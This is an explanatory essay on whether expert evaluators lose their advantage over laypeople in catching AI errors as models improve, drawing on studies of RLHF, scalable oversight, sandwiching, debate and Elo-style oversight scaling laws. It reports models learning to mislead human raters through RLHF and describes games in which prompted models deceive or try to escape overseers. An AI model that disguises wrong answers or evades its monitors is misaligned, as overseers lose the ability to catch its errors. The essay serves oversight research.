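# Whether Expert Evaluators Lose Their Advantage as AI Models Become More Capable

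## What the expert advantage is and how it can shrink

Expert evaluators of AI are people who judge a model's answers in a field where they have training, such as physicians who read medical advice or programmers who read code. They tend to catch more wrong answers than people without that training. It is an open question whether they will keep this advantage as models become more capable. The question matters because developers use human judgments to train and check their models.

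For example, on HealthTap, a website where physicians answer patients' questions, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, a condition in which air collects under the skin. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A physician on the site had answered no. The air usually comes from a collapsed lung, the treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs, and lung reduction is an elective procedure that does nothing for an acute problem. GPT-3's answer sounds sensibly cautious to a layperson, who would need to know where the air comes from to see that the surgery is the wrong treatment.

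Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 such questions and had four physicians grade GPT-3's answers. The physicians put 44% of them in the low-accuracy group. About a hundred online participants then judged a sample without knowing the source of each answer. They called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the answers written by doctors. The low-accuracy group covers answers that most of the physicians marked "maybe" or worse, so some were doubtful rather than plainly false. GPT-3 is long out of date, but laypeople still get bad medical answers with no physician to check them. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor, lists dangerous advice to cancer and liver patients in the summaries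 above Google's search results.

### Why developers depend on evaluators

Developers train most language models partly on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare many of the model's outputs. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because paying a person to judge every output during training would cost too much. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

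*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a human rater thinks it is correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct outputs but train on the reward model's score. Establishing whether an output is correct on a hard task usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at the scale of training. Ordinary raters work fast (perhaps a minute per judgment on public comparison sites). They overlook subtle errors and approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

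A reward model that learns from such ratings misses the same errors, and training then reinforces whatever earned approval, right or wrong. Optimization pressure is the amount of search or training used to produce outputs that score well with an evaluator or a stand-in for one. It can lead to unintended sophistry, in which a model learns to make wrong answers look right even though its developers never aimed for this. Wen and colleagues found signs of it in their RLHF experiment. An evaluator who catches an error therefore protects the user from a wrong answer and also prevents training from rewarding it.

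### Expertise, intelligence, time and tools

The expert advantage is how much better an expert is than a layperson at telling right AI answers from wrong ones when both have the same time and tools. Time and tools are held equal because a person with more of either can outperform another without having more training in the field.

The simplest advantage an evaluator can have is more time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people multiple-choice questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. Any college-educated English speaker can answer the questions after reading for 15 to 30 minutes. The participants had only five minutes, and four of the five averaged 49% without a model's help. Someone with half an hour would have had an expert's advantage over them.

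The fifth participant scored 89% under the same limit. On a second task, a set of exam questions from many subjects, another participant scored 84% while the other four averaged 57%. The researchers left both high scorers out of the results because the experiment needed people who lacked something the model could supply. It is unknown why these two did so well. General intelligence, wide reading or effort may have contributed, but extra time did not. General intelligence is separate from expertise and may protect against different errors.

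Tools can matter just as much. The programmers whom Wen and colleagues recruited had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The benchmark that supplied the correct verdicts has an average of 34 tests per problem, which people wrote without a time limit.

General education is a poor substitute for training in the field. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), most of the laypeople had undergraduate degrees, often in a science, and they still rated scientific conclusions as more credible and more widely applicable than experts did. The experts were more cautious, but this doesn't show that they were right. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man whose college studies in nutrition inspired him to experiment on his diet. After consulting ChatGPT,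 he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and he spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning and psychosis. His physicians never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, its answer included bromide without a specific health warning. They thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested bromide.

Evaluators with more training do not always find more errors, either. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of physicians and ChatGPT on questions about medication, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert read the same 70 chatbot answers. They found factual errors in 45.7%, 32.9% and 55.7% of them, respectively. There was apparently only one evaluator at each level, so these may be differences between three individuals. The expert also found errors in 17.1% of the physicians' answers,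 against 5.7% for the beginner, so the gap between the two was about as large for physicians as for the chatbot. The expert may have known more or may just have been stricter.

### Three measures of the advantage

Measuring how well an evaluator catches errors requires two rates, because an evaluator who rejects everything catches every error but is useless. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as right, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that she rejects. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that grades teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted, so their false positive rate was 56%, and their false alarm rate was 10%. Catching an error helps only if the evaluator acts on it, and these experts rarely did. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a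 planted error and in 17% of the cases without one.

The false positive rate depends on how researchers count indecision. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how users judge a chatbot's medical advice, 27.0% of participants agreed that one piece of wrong advice on chest pain was accurate, 31.3% were neutral and 41.7% disagreed. The false positive rate is 27% if only agreement counts as acceptance and 58% if everything short of disagreement does. (Laypeople are not helpless either: 58.3% rejected a piece of wrong advice about a rash.)

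Researchers can then compare an expert with a layperson in three ways.

- **The difference in accuracy** is the expert's share of correct verdicts minus the layperson's. If both accept every right answer, it equals the share of answers that are wrong, multiplied by the difference between the two false positive rates.
- **The ratio of odds** starts from the number of errors an evaluator catches for each one she misses. An expert who catches four for every miss has odds of 4, a layperson who catches one for every miss has odds of 1, and the ratio is 4. Elo ratings, the skill scores of chess, rest on the same kind of odds.
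- **The number of wrong answers accepted** is a plain count of the errors that get past each evaluator. It is the measure closest to the harm.

Accuracy can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose an expert with the rates from *EduPanel* reads 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. She catches 22 of the 50 but also rejects 95 right answers, so her accuracy is 87.7%. Someone who accepts every answer without reading it scores higher, at 95%, despite showing pure deference, which means accepting the model's answer without independent grounds for it.

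### Fewer errors, or errors that are harder to catch

The expert advantage can shrink because the model makes fewer errors or because its errors become harder to catch. Only the second change reduces the protection an expert provides, because an expert who still stops 80% of a smaller number of errors protects as well as before.

The following numbers are invented. A model gives 1,000 answers, of which 400 are wrong. The expert accepts 20% of the wrong answers (80) and the layperson accepts 50% (200). A later model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. The expert accepts 60% of those (30) and the layperson accepts 66% (33). In both cases, the expert and the layperson accept every right answer. These are the first and fourth cases in the table, which also includes three variations.

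| Invented case | Wrong answers | Expert accepts | Layperson accepts | Difference in accuracy | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 400 | 80 (20%) | 200 (50%) | 12 points | 4.0 |
| Fewer errors, as easy to catch | 50 | 10 (20%) | 25 (50%) | 1.5 points | 4.0 |
| As many errors, harder to catch | 400 | 240 (60%) | 264 (66%) | 2.4 points | 1.3 |
| Later model: fewer errors, harder to catch | 50 | 30 (60%) | 33 (66%) | 0.3 points | 1.3 |
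| As many errors, harder mostly for laypeople | 400 | 120 (30%) | 320 (80%) | 20 points | 9.3 |

With the later model, the expert lets through 30 errors instead of 80, and her accuracy rises from 92% to 97%, so the user is better off. But the number of errors she stops that the layperson would let pass falls fortyfold, from 120 to 3. Part of that drop is due to the model making one-eighth as many errors. The rest is lost protection, because the gap between the expert's and the layperson's false positive rates shrank by a factor of five, from 30 percentage points to 6.

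The variations show that the measures do not always change together. When the only change is that errors become rarer, the difference in accuracy falls to an eighth of its original value, while the ratio of odds stays the same. In the last row, the expert's advantage over the layperson grows by both measures, but she protects less well against errors, letting through 120 wrong answers instead of 80.

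Real data from newer models mostly show errors becoming rarer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 patients' questions. The physicians flagged invented facts in at most 0.7% of their ratings for each model. They still rated the models differently on accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The groups were small and used different scales, so the results can't measure the size of the expert advantage, but they suggest that physicians could still see differences in quality when there were almost no fabrications.

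An evaluator's false positive rate can rise because the model stops making easily caught errors, even if the remaining errors are no harder to catch than before. In the invented example, suppose that the later model's 50 errors were already among the earlier model's 400, and that the expert had always accepted 30 of those 50 and the layperson 33. The later model has stopped making the other 350 errors, most of which the expert caught. Her false positive rate triples although none of the remaining errors has changed, and she was never much better than the layperson at catching them. To tell whether errors have become harder to catch, researchers have to compare false positive rates on the same questions. Wen and colleagues did this by including only questions that their model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

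### Lasting protection or temporary margin

On one view, expertise is a lasting protection. A physician who knows what causes subcutaneous emphysema can judge a model's answer by that knowledge, however well the answer is written. Shekar and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend that, at a minimum, a physician stay in the loop to filter out inaccurate advice. They do not say how long this filter would keep working.

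The opposing view is that experts' advantage is temporary. Experts are harder to fool than laypeople, but only by some amount, and enough capability or optimization pressure will eliminate that difference. Wen and colleagues lean toward this view when they warn that future systems might become better at misleading people. Bowman and colleagues plan for a large capability gap, where a model's ability in a task far exceeds the evaluator's. They study scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system, and they want methods that still work once AI systems outperform the best experts. They propose experiments called sandwiching, in which the model's knowledge falls between that of lay users and that of experts, and the experts check the result at the end, with the aim of eventually not needing them.

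Both sides can accept that experts will have fewer errors to catch as models err less often, but they disagree about whether experts will remain better than laypeople at catching the errors that are left. If the expert advantage lasts, experts' false positive rate on comparable questions will stay well below laypeople's however wide the capability gap becomes; otherwise, the two rates will converge.

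## How a fixed advantage behaves as the capability gap widens

An expert's false positive rate can converge with a layperson's even if the expert has lost no skill. A good club chess player may stay well ahead of a beginner for life, but a modern chess program beats both in practically every game. The club player's lead shows in the results only against opponents near his own level.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a system that tries to get past it, called the Houdini. When a person judges a model's answers, each wrong answer that the model tries to pass off as right can count as one game. The person wins by catching it and loses by accepting it, so her false positive rate is the share of games she loses. Only language models played in the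 paper's experiments, but the arithmetic is the same for a human overseer.

### A layperson at 1000 and an expert at 1200

The framework uses the standard Elo formula. If the overseer's rating is E and the model's rating is M, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − E) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. Only the difference between ratings affects the odds, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating leaves the odds the same. The 400 is a chess convention that gives a player with a 400-point lead odds of ten to one.

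Suppose a layperson has a rating of 1000 at spotting wrong answers in some field and an expert has 1200. The table shows how often each would win against four imaginary models.

| Model's rating | Layperson wins | Expert wins | Difference | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 91% | 97% | 6 points | 3.16 |
| 1100 | 36% | 64% | 28 points | 3.16 |
| 1400 | 9% | 24% | 15 points | 3.16 |
| 1800 | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3.16 |

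A fixed lead in Elo points is equivalent to a constant ratio of odds, because the model's rating cancels out. An overseer rated E has odds of 10^((E − M) / 400) of beating a model rated M. If the expert is rated 200 points above the layperson, dividing the expert's odds by the layperson's gives 10^(200/400), or about 3.16.

The difference in percentage points, however, is small against the weakest model, because both people catch nearly everything. It peaks when the model's rating is midway between theirs, then almost vanishes as the model improves further, because both miss nearly everything.

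Against the model at 600, the layperson accepts 9% of the wrong answers and the expert 3%, so using the expert removes two-thirds of the harm. Against the model at 1800, the layperson accepts 99% and the expert 97%. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, the expert stops 31 and the layperson 10. The expert still catches about three times as many errors, but she misses too many to be useful as a filter.

The expert's 200-point lead also delays her decline. She fares against a model at 1300 exactly as the layperson did against a model at 1100, and the same lag holds at every other rating. How long the delay lasts depends on how quickly models gain points in this game.

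### How general ability turns into skill at a game

Engels and colleagues propose a simple curve that links a player's general ability to its rating in a game. The curve is flat, then rises in a straight line, then goes flat again. They call it a double ReLU, after a function common in neural networks that is zero up to a threshold and a straight line beyond it. Four numbers fix its shape:

- The lower threshold is the least general ability with which more ability starts to help. A toddler who can't make legal chess moves is below it.
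- The floor is the rating of every player below that threshold.
- The slope is the number of rating points that each further point of general ability adds. At a slope of 0.5, a model has to gain 200 points of general ability to gain 100 in the game.
- The upper threshold is the general ability beyond which nobody can play the game any better. The rating there is the ceiling.

With a floor of 800, thresholds at 1000 and 1400 and a slope of 0.5, a model with a general ability of 1200 would have a rating of 900 in the game. Every model with a general ability above 1400 would have a rating of 1000.

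The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. They list 14 models, from a small Llama 3.2 at 1103 to GPT-4o at 1377, and ran most of the games in early 2025. Models played both as overseer and as the overseen system, so for each game the researchers found the pair of ratings for each model that best explained who had beaten whom. They then fitted the curve, keeping a flat stretch only where it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

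### What the slopes decide

Each game has two curves, one for overseers and one for the systems they oversee. If both sides gain general ability at the same pace, the side with the steeper curve pulls ahead.

Mafia is a party game in which most players are villagers and a hidden minority is the Mafia. In this version, five villagers acted as the overseers against one Mafia player, who secretly eliminated a villager each night. Each day, the remaining players discussed who the Mafia player might be and voted someone out. Ratings rose roughly linearly with general ability in both roles, but they rose faster for villagers, so more ability helped models detect a liar more than it helped them lie. Engels and colleagues tried only this line-up and warn that a different number of Mafia players could change the slopes.

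In debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge, acting as the overseer, picked a side without seeing the source text behind the question. Judges' ratings rose with general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed about level, and this pattern held on all four sets of questions. This is probably because each result pairs one judging model with one debating model, so a more able debating model seems to have strengthened the advocate for the right answer as well as the advocate for the wrong one. (A later section covers how human and model judges do in debates.) The other two games dealt with code and a simulated escape. As ability grew, one of them favored the overseen model and the other favored the overseer.

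The blog post *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* calls the Mafia result good for oversight, since monitors improve faster than adversaries. That is true if the overseer is a model that developers can replace with a better one. A physician's general ability hardly changes between one generation of models and the next, so the change in her advantage depends only on the slope of the model she oversees.

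Suppose the same expert, rated 1200, and layperson, rated 1000, face a model that starts with a rating of 1100 in the game and then gains 400 points of general ability. If the model's slope is 1, its rating rises to 1500, so the expert's win rate drops from 64% to 15% and the layperson's from 36% to 5%. If the slope is 0.5, their win rates fall to 36% and 15%. If the slope is zero, their win rates stay the same, and the expert keeps her lead of 28 percentage points indefinitely.

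By this reasoning, the debate result is far more encouraging for human experts than the Mafia result. A human villager of fixed ability would do worse against each new generation of lying models, even though the slopes in Mafia favor villagers. A human judge of debates would keep the same advantage, provided that debaters gain nothing from general ability and that this holds for models much stronger than GPT-4o. A flat line over a range of fewer than 300 points is weak evidence for the second condition.

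### Chains of overseers

Nested oversight is one way to handle a widening gap without relying on people alone. A trusted weak overseer supervises a somewhat stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one, and so on up to the target model. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes the gap at each one smaller but also creates more points where oversight can fail.

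A hypothetical example shows the trade-off. Both slopes are 1, the target is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and overseers have a 300-point lead in the game over a system of equal ability. With one link, the overseer is 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. With two links, each overseer is 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, so both succeed 41% of the time. With three links, the chance that all succeed falls to 38%. If overseers had no lead, one link would succeed 9% of the time and two links only 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that one link is best in that case.

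An expert improves only the link she oversees in such a chain. Suppose the first overseer in the two-link example is a person, and an expert rated 200 points higher replaces her. The first link then holds 85% of the time instead of 64%, and the chain succeeds 54% of the time instead of 41%. The second link doesn't improve because its overseer is a model.

Using the slopes from their own games, the researchers estimate that when the target is 400 points above the first overseer, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 13.5% in Mafia. The debate figure is less than two percentage points better than guessing, because a judge who flips a coin between two answers is right half the time. Random play almost never wins in the other games, so the contrast is less impressive than it looks.

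Both figures are also extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models on the list are only 274 points apart, and the calculation assumes that neither curve ever levels off. In the blog post, the success rate falls to nearly zero in all the games at a gap of about 1,000 points, while in the paper, the success rate in debate levels off near 50%. With a floor of 50%, experts' accuracy would stop falling at chance, because experts and laypeople are both right about half the time when a task offers two answers and they can no longer tell them apart.

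### Tasks that a player can master

Engels and colleagues used a counting game to look for all three stretches of the curve. Two players take turns counting upward from 1, saying one to four numbers at a time, and whoever says "21" wins. Each model wrote a program for the game, and the programs then played each other. Weak models often broke the rules, and their ratings were low and flat. Ratings then rose with general ability and leveled off again among the strongest models because they had found the winning strategy.

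That strategy is short enough to memorize. The first player says "1" and then always stops at 6, 11 and 16, which she can do whatever her opponent does. A person who knows this and moves first will beat any opponent, even one far more intelligent.

An upper plateau could protect an expert in the same way. Once a model reaches its ceiling in a task, further ability brings it no more wins, so an evaluator who was keeping up with it still can. If the imaginary model's rating stops at 1100, the expert keeps catching 64% of its wrong answers and the layperson 36%. If it stops at 1300, the expert keeps catching 36% and the layperson 15%.

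So a plateau stops the decline, but it may stop it at a poor level. When two perfect players play the counting game, the one who moves first always wins. For an evaluator, the equivalent of moving first might be a test that no wrong answer can pass, such as a complete check of a short calculation. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study wrote a few simple tests, which fell well short of that. The expert advantage also disappears if the task is so easy that laypeople master it too, as with tic-tac-toe. It lasts only where the model levels off, the expert can match it, and the layperson can't.

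It is unclear how many real tasks are like this. Checking whether a drug dose is within the safe range may be one, since a physician can look up the range and no argument changes it. Engels and colleagues saw no such ceiling in Mafia, where ratings kept rising across the whole range of models.

### How far this applies to people

The framework predicts a player's rating in a game from general ability alone, with no term for training, so two equally intelligent people would get the same rating even if one were a cardiologist judging advice about the heart. Representing an expert requires adding her lead by hand, like the 200 points in the worked example. The study did not measure such a lead because it had no human participants. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a comparison of human and model deception, points out the same problem with earlier Mafia ratings, which place models relative to each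 other but give no way to compare them with people.

Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of general ability. Its ratings come from human votes, so a model that has learned to please voters looks more able than it is. Engels and colleagues suspect this explains why a few models did worse or better at the counting game than their Arena ratings predicted. They also concede that they only prompted their models to deceive, whereas training them to deceive would be a more realistic test.

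Newer rankings give more reason to doubt that one number can measure ability in every game. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 39 models at chess and puts Gemini 3.8 Flash 87 points above Gemini 4 Argon, a next-generation model. Flash also wrote almost four times as many tokens per turn, so some of its lead may come from thinking for longer. In *SocialGym* (2026), which covers 18 competitive games, one small model came second in simple games of strategic choice, while a larger model from the same family came last. In negotiation, nine of the ten models were within 27 points of each other, which suggests a slope close to zero among those models. Differences between models were also over three times as large in open-ended games as in single-round games. If that holds for evaluators, a more able model would have more room to use its ability in a long conversation than in a single answer.

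The skill that matters may be narrower still. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had stronger models criticize proposed answers in front of weaker model judges. The criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the judge's raw ability did not predict whether it would help. They tested only five pairs of models, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so the finding is tentative but worth testing further.

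Two 2026 studies of human evaluators bear on the question but don't settle it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 decisions from people without training in the topics. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the debates and no experts took part, the study measures only laypeople's accuracy at one level of model capability. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people who supervised coding agents and found that the share of defects they caught varied a great deal between tasks, while their confidence hardly changed. A single rating per person would hide that variation, and the participants would not have noticed when they were outmatched.

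A direct test would have experts and laypeople judge answers from several models of increasing ability on comparable questions. Some of the answers would have to be correct, so that the test also counts false alarms. If false positive rates converged, a steady odds ratio between experts and laypeople would indicate that the experts had kept their advantage but the models had become too capable for it to matter as much, while a falling ratio would indicate that the advantage had shrunk.

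In the previous section's invented case, where errors became harder to catch, the expert's lead over the layperson fell from about 240 Elo points to 45. If she had kept her original lead, she would still have caught 67% of the wrong answers instead of 40%.

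## Advantage that comes from knowing what the model does not

The most direct way to catch a wrong answer is to already know the right one, which requires no skill at weighing arguments. This advantage exists only where the evaluator knows something the model does not, so it should shrink as models learn more. One of the first experiments on scalable oversight shows how easily such knowledge can be mistaken for skill at judging a model.

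### A model between laypeople and experts

A method for overseeing models that outperform every expert is hard to test, because nobody can check the result. Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, gets around this by using a model that experts can still check. Laypeople try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting experts or anything experts have written. In Cotra's example, they try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. Once the laypeople are convinced they have succeeded, experts grade the result. If it is poor, the researchers change the method and try again. They want a method that works on the first attempt across many tasks, because that would give them some reason to trust it where no expert can check.

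Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could talk to a 52-billion-parameter chatbot trained with RLHF but could not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task was QuALITY, the timed reading test described earlier. The other was MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. Each question had four options. Four people per task answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it, not counting two high scorers whom the researchers excluded.

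| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, depending on the prompt | 57.2–65.6% | 59.2–66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points above the model's best score on both tasks, and 18 and 28 points above people working without it. Their notes suggested that they had learned how to judge its answers. They came to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between to expose contradictions. On the reading test, they asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the story.

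Their confidence rose more than their accuracy did, from an average of 54% to 80% on MMLU. When the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues found the results encouraging but did not think plain conversation would be enough to oversee more capable models. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do for a model that outperforms every expert.

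### Answer what you know and defer on the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for part of the gain. They suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. On MMLU, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one. Participants did best on the questions where they sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

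The evidence for this is indirect. People probably question a model for longer when a problem is hard, and they would get more of the hard problems wrong even if the questioning helped.

Still, simple arithmetic shows how much the rule could achieve. Suppose an evaluator knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right with probability m. She gets everything she knows right. On the remaining share, 1 − k, she accepts the model's answer, which is right with probability m. Together they score

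joint accuracy = k + (1 − k)m

This is higher than both k and m unless the evaluator or the model knows everything or nothing. The pair therefore does better than either would alone, even though the evaluator never examines an argument.

The formula for the joint score fits the MMLU results well. Someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 alone. The participants scored 57.2% alone, which implies that they knew about 43% of the answers. The formula predicts a joint score of 76% if the model is right 57.2% of the time, and 80% if it is right 65.6% of the time, as it was with the best prompt. The participants scored 75.4% with the model, no better than the formula predicts.

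On the reading test, the same calculation predicts a score between 72% and 77%, and the participants scored 76.8%, but this match may be a coincidence. Recchia and colleagues argue that the rule would have been useless on this test because nobody had time to read the story, and they found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Their argument may go too far, since people alone scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. But participants could also check the model's quotations against the text, and success at that could have produced the same score, so the totals are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

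### When the model knows what the expert knows

If an expert and a layperson both follow the rule with the same model, the expert's lead in accuracy is the difference between their values of k, multiplied by 1 − m. Suppose the expert knows half of the answers and the layperson a tenth. With a model that is right 60% of the time, they score 80% and 64%, so the expert leads by 16 points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they score 97.5% and 95.5%, so the expert leads by only 2 points.

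The formula assumes that the model is equally likely to be right whether or not the evaluator knows the answer. If so, the false positive rates stay at 50% for the expert and 90% for the layperson, and the expert's lead shrinks only because the model makes fewer errors.

The assumption becomes doubtful as models improve. Experts learn from textbooks and articles, and models train on many of the same texts, so the first errors a model stops making may be the ones an expert would have recognized. The table below shows invented results for 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. The expert again knows half of the answers. The layperson knows a tenth, all of which the expert also knows.

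| Where the 50 errors fall | Expert accepts | Layperson accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all questions | 25 (50%) | 45 (90%) |
| Four times as often where the expert doesn't know the answer | 40 (80%) | 48 (96%) |
| Only where the expert doesn't know the answer | 50 (100%) | 50 (100%) |

In the last row, the model knows everything the expert knows. She agrees with it whenever she knows the answer and defers to it whenever she doesn't, so she adds nothing. If the model instead made all its errors on questions the expert knows, she would catch every one. The model is right 95% of the time in all of these cases, so its accuracy limits her lead to 5 points but doesn't determine how much protection she provides.

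Recchia and colleagues conclude that the rule stops providing meaningful oversight as models become more capable. In a longer version of the paper, also called *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because future models will probably have more complete factual knowledge. In other words, they predict that models will move down the table. This is plausible, but nobody in these experiments measured how much the knowledge of experts and models overlaps. Recchia and colleagues also object that an evaluator who follows the rule accepts every error on questions she can't answer herself, which are the questions scalable oversight is meant for. This objection applies to today's models too.

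They raise a similar doubt about the debate results of Engels and colleagues, in which more capable judges won more often. The questions were equally hard throughout, so the better judges may have known more of the answers without being better at following a debate.

### When people only think they know

Recchia and colleagues next tested people on questions that few laypeople could answer, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants received four two-option questions, one from each subject. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants first guessed on their own, then questioned the model, typically for about seven minutes per question. The instructions recommended the tactics that had seemed to help in Bowman and colleagues'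 experiment and prohibited searching the web.

Recchia and colleagues report that participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model, but would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers. The half who had read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation scored 73%, and the other half scored 69%. Only the group that had not read the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone.

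On questions with two options, a score of 55% implies that participants knew about a tenth of the answers, the same as the layperson in the worked example. The deference rule would then have given them 77.5%. They scored lower partly because they overestimated what they knew. Even on the questions where they felt they were doing more than guessing, their first answers were right only 60% of the time.

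The formula can include this kind of mistake. If c is the chance that an evaluator is right when she believes she knows the answer, and k is now the share of questions on which she believes this, joint accuracy becomes kc + (1 − k)m. Overruling the model then improves accuracy only if c is greater than m. Suppose an expert feels sure on half of the questions and is right on 90% of those. With a model that is right 60% of the time, the two score 75% together, which is better than the model alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they score 92.5%, which is worse than the model alone because the model is now more reliable than her confident judgment.

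Recchia and colleagues summarize a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that fits this pattern. Across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The overall loss did not appear when the analysis included only the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

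Participants in the law, surgery and Lojban study did catch some errors. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per person, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them. But they failed to reach the right answer in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where the model's direct answer was right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants succeeded through scrutiny rather than prior knowledge, either catching the chatbot in a contradiction or working out the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn, however, that such scrutiny would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or a capable deceiver.

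Reasoning ability made little difference. Participants' accuracy had a correlation of 0.25 with their numeracy scores and 0.15 with their scores on syllogisms, which are short logic problems about whether a conclusion follows. These correspond to about 6% and 2% of the variation in accuracy. Two other reasoning tests showed no link, and neither numeracy nor syllogisms predicted performance in the fuller statistical models. But each person answered only four questions, which makes the measure of accuracy very noisy and would hide a moderate link. The results therefore don't rule out that intelligence protects people (a later section covers this in the context of persuasion).

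### Research after reading the answer

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people research what they didn't know. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to each answer 48 questions from the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read a detailed answer from GPT-4 and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave their final estimates. Participants knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right, and 75% of them were in fact right. Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

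The list didn't help. Participants who had it got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened in both groups, and even among later participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to detect errors. But many treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes.

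Laypeople struggled partly because they didn't know where to look. Experts reviewed the research points for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged that only 39% of the points, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, would probably lead a layperson toward the right answer. Someone with training in the field could have skipped many of the unhelpful points. Expertise may therefore help even with questions that an expert can't answer from memory, and the deference formula doesn't include this benefit. Recchia and colleagues accept that confirmation bias may be weaker when experts do the judging.

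Recchia and colleagues report that ten more people did the same task with online research but no AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. With two options per question, people who found 46% of the answers and guessed the rest would average 73%. If the 106 had found as many answers and deferred to GPT-4 only on the rest, they would have scored about 87%. Reading GPT-4's answer first may have kept them from finding most of what they could have found on their own. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers added the group of ten later and did not randomly assign people to it.

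The study also allowed a rough comparison of experts with laypeople, because some participants had professional experience in medicine or law. This experience had no significant effect on how much probability they gave to the right answers. But only 16 people reported medical experience and 10 legal experience, and these counts included students. The analysis also pooled all four subjects, so the questions on law and Lojban could have hidden a doctor's advantage on surgery questions.

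### GPQA, a test on which experts used to lead

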